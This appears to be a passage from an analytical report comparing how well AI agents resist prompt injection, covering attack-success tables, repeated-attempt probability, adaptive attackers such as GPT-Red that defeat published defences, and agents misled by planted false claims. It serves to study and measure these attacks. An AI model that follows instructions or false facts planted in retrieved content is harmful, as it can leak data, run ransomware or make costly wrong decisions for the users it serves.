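PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* gives a broad independent comparison of 22 models, including some released in autumn 2026. It starts from the tasks in GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and adds attacks based on ones that the company's own researchers have found in real products. One task, for example, is to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. The attacker's aims are serious security breaches such as stealing data or installing ransomware. These are some of the results, with every model at medium reasoning effort:

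| Model | Attack success | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

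The margins of error are too wide to rank neighbouring models, though Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Fable 5.2 is probably real. The table has no result for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Fable 5.2's result gives a rough idea of how Claude Mythos 5.2 would perform, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse.

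Newer models don't always resist attacks better. Attacks succeeded more often against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro than against Kimi K3, and Fable 5.2 did no better than Opus 5, which is several months older. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable, and it promotes the benchmark as having the highest attack success rates on leading models. A test built to be hard is useful for comparing models, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users will encounter successful attacks.

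The laboratories' own tests give lower attack success rates. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports results that OpenAI published in October, which put GPT-6 Sol's robustness at 99.99% against direct attacks, where the user tries to override the rules, and 97.13% against indirect ones. For the earlier GPT-5.6 models, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks. OpenAI's models have improved against both kinds of attack, but indirect attacks remain much harder to stop.

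Anthropic's results vary with the kind of agent. According to The Decoder, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5, so resistance to injection evidently depends on more than general ability. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

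The absence of successful attacks in the browser test is impressive, but it doesn't mean the risk is zero. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Real attackers also look for whatever the test left out, rather than sampling at random. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

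How resistant a model appears can depend heavily on the test. The success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.77% in OpenAI's tests and 33.3% in PromptArmor's, nearly nine times as high. The two sets of tests used different tasks and attacks, and may have counted attempts differently, so neither figure is wrong.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability r, and the result of one attempt tells us nothing about the next. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − r)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

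1 − (1 − r)^n

OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Sol implies that r is about 2.87%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 25% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 95% chance in a hundred, which could be a hundred emails sent to an agent at almost no cost.

The attempts can target different people. If a thousand agents read the same planted web page, and each has a 2.87% chance of following it, the attacker can expect about 29 successes. That average holds even if the agents' responses are correlated, but the actual number could then be much further from 29. If the agents run the same model, for example, they may respond alike, so nearly all of them might follow the page, or none might.

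Independence is a strong assumption, and figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show how badly it can fail. VentureBeat reports the results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking switched on:

| Attempts | Added safeguards | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 17.8% |
| 200 | No | 78.6% |
| 200 | Yes | 57.1% |

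With r = 17.8%, the formula predicts a 79% chance of success after eight attempts and nearly 100% long before 200, but the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%.

The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If an attack works half the time in one scenario and never in four others, its average success rate per attempt is 10%, so the formula predicts success in 65% of scenarios after ten attempts. The real figure can't exceed 20%, because only one of the five scenarios is vulnerable. Whenever success rates differ between scenarios, putting the average into the formula overstates the share of scenarios in which repeated attacks succeed.

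The formula can also understate the danger, because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. An attacker who sees how the agent responded can improve the next attempt.

In a constrained coding environment, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without added safeguards. Persistent attackers fooled the graphical agent running on the same model most of the time, so a single score for the model would be misleading. Even with safeguards, more than half of the attacks on the graphical agent eventually succeeded.

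A published score can mean very different things depending on how many attempts it covers. PromptArmor labels its leaderboard "k=5", which in tests like these normally refers to five attempts. If Fable 5.2's 10.0% is the average success rate of a single attempt, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 41% of the time. If it is the share of cases in which any of the five attempts succeeded, the rate per attempt is only about 2.1%. On this second reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate would be about 7.8% per attempt, still twice what OpenAI found.

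It would help if every laboratory published the whole curve of attack success, from one attempt to several hundred, for each kind of agent, with and without safeguards. Anthropic has gone furthest towards this. One of its system cards has separate sections on adaptive attackers for coding, computer use and browsing, and also covers a live bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses.

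### What adaptive attackers found

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. This matters because a fixed set of attacks becomes easier to stop over time, as developers train models and tune filters on similar attacks.

OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play, rewarding it for successful attacks. OpenAI then compared it with human red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, in a copy of an indirect prompt injection arena that Dziemian and colleagues built in 2025. GPT-Red hadn't trained on the scenarios used. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans.

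Both results are for GPT-5.1, so a model's score depends partly on who attacks it. The human result alone would have made GPT-5.1 look fairly safe. The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found at least one attack that worked, so it can't be compared with the average rates per attempt for GPT-5.6, which is also a newer model. OpenAI's training against its automated attackers should make later models more resistant, but it may also make them look more resistant than they are when tested against those same attackers.

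Published defences have done badly against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get a model to break its rules), including Spotlighting, Sandwich, MELON and Meta-SecAlign. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. In a related competition with several hundred participants, people found ways past all the defences they faced.

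AgentSentry and IH-Challenge each attacked their own defences, and tests of this kind tend to report milder results than attacks by outsiders. These defences may be stronger, but their developers may also have had less time or less incentive to break them. An outside team with a large budget would provide a better test.

None of the 12 defences was a system like CaMeL that fixes the plan in advance. If ordinary software in such a system blocks every step outside the plan, then r = 0 for attacks that need an extra step, and the formula gives zero for any number of attempts. More persuasive writing wouldn't help the attacker, though they could still look for errors in the software. For attacks on the values passed to permitted tools, such as the amount of an electricity bill, r can still be above zero.

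A filter or a trained model offers no such guarantee, because its r is small but positive, but it can still be useful. Cutting r from 3% to 0.3% reduces the chance of at least one success in a hundred independent attempts from 95% to 26%, and an operator who notices the failed attempts may be able to block the attacker before the hundredth.

### What the scores count as an attack

These scores mostly concern planted commands. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI's indirect test embeds malicious instructions in material that reaches the model through a tool. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, October 2026) likewise defines the attack as instructions embedded in content that an agent retrieves. Its adaptive method, based on a study of 14 models, improves on a fixed list of attacks, but adapting the wording of an instruction is different from replacing the instruction with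 a plausible false fact.

PromptArmor defines an attack's success by the damage done, which could in principle include damage from a false claim, but the attack objectives it uses are breaches such as theft and ransomware. If someone planted a false credit rating in a document that the agent reads while analysing the bond portfolio, the agent might recommend the wrong trade without leaking data or running harmful code. This task tampering would matter to the investor at least as much as many security breaches.

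A model's success at resisting planted commands is weak evidence that it will resist planted false claims. In Gong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed commands far more often when they fell within the user's task than when they were unrelated to it, though Opus 5 resisted much better. All of these attacks used commands, so the tests did not show how either model handles false claims.

Neither the refund tests nor the email tests included Fable 5.2, GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so we can't assume that these newer models are as easy to deceive as their predecessors. Their low scores on commands don't prove that they are harder to deceive, either.

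### Whether stronger reasoning helps

A model that reasons for longer has more chances to detect that two figures differ. In the refund dispute, it might compare the buyer's total with the order record, then look up the platform's policy on repair allowances to find out why they differ. The open models that recovered from errors inserted into their mathematical reasoning did something similar.

But a capable model can also make a false premise more convincing, as the IT agent did when it added the server's exact version to its false diagnosis. Stronger planners were also easier to divert with malicious companion tools.

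Comparisons between models don't settle the matter, because models differ in much more than reasoning. Even one model's resistance can depend on the setting, as GPT-5.6-luna's did in the robot simulators. The newest models also still seem to misjudge what they read when nobody is attacking them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing literature that is only superficially relevant. That finding comes from a biology exercise, so it only hints at how the model would treat a seller's irrelevant claim about a camera shutter.

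Reasoning probably helps most when the agent has access to evidence that contradicts the claim and looks for it. It can't help if no such evidence is available, as with the email about the department head's approval.

Researchers could separate these effects by running the same model on the refund cases with low and high reasoning effort and checking whether it opens the order record before it pays. They could repeat the test with the record removed. If extra reasoning made the model open the record more often, it would be a useful defence for tasks with a reliable record. If the model opened the record just as often but overpaid more, it would be using the extra reasoning to explain away the conflict.
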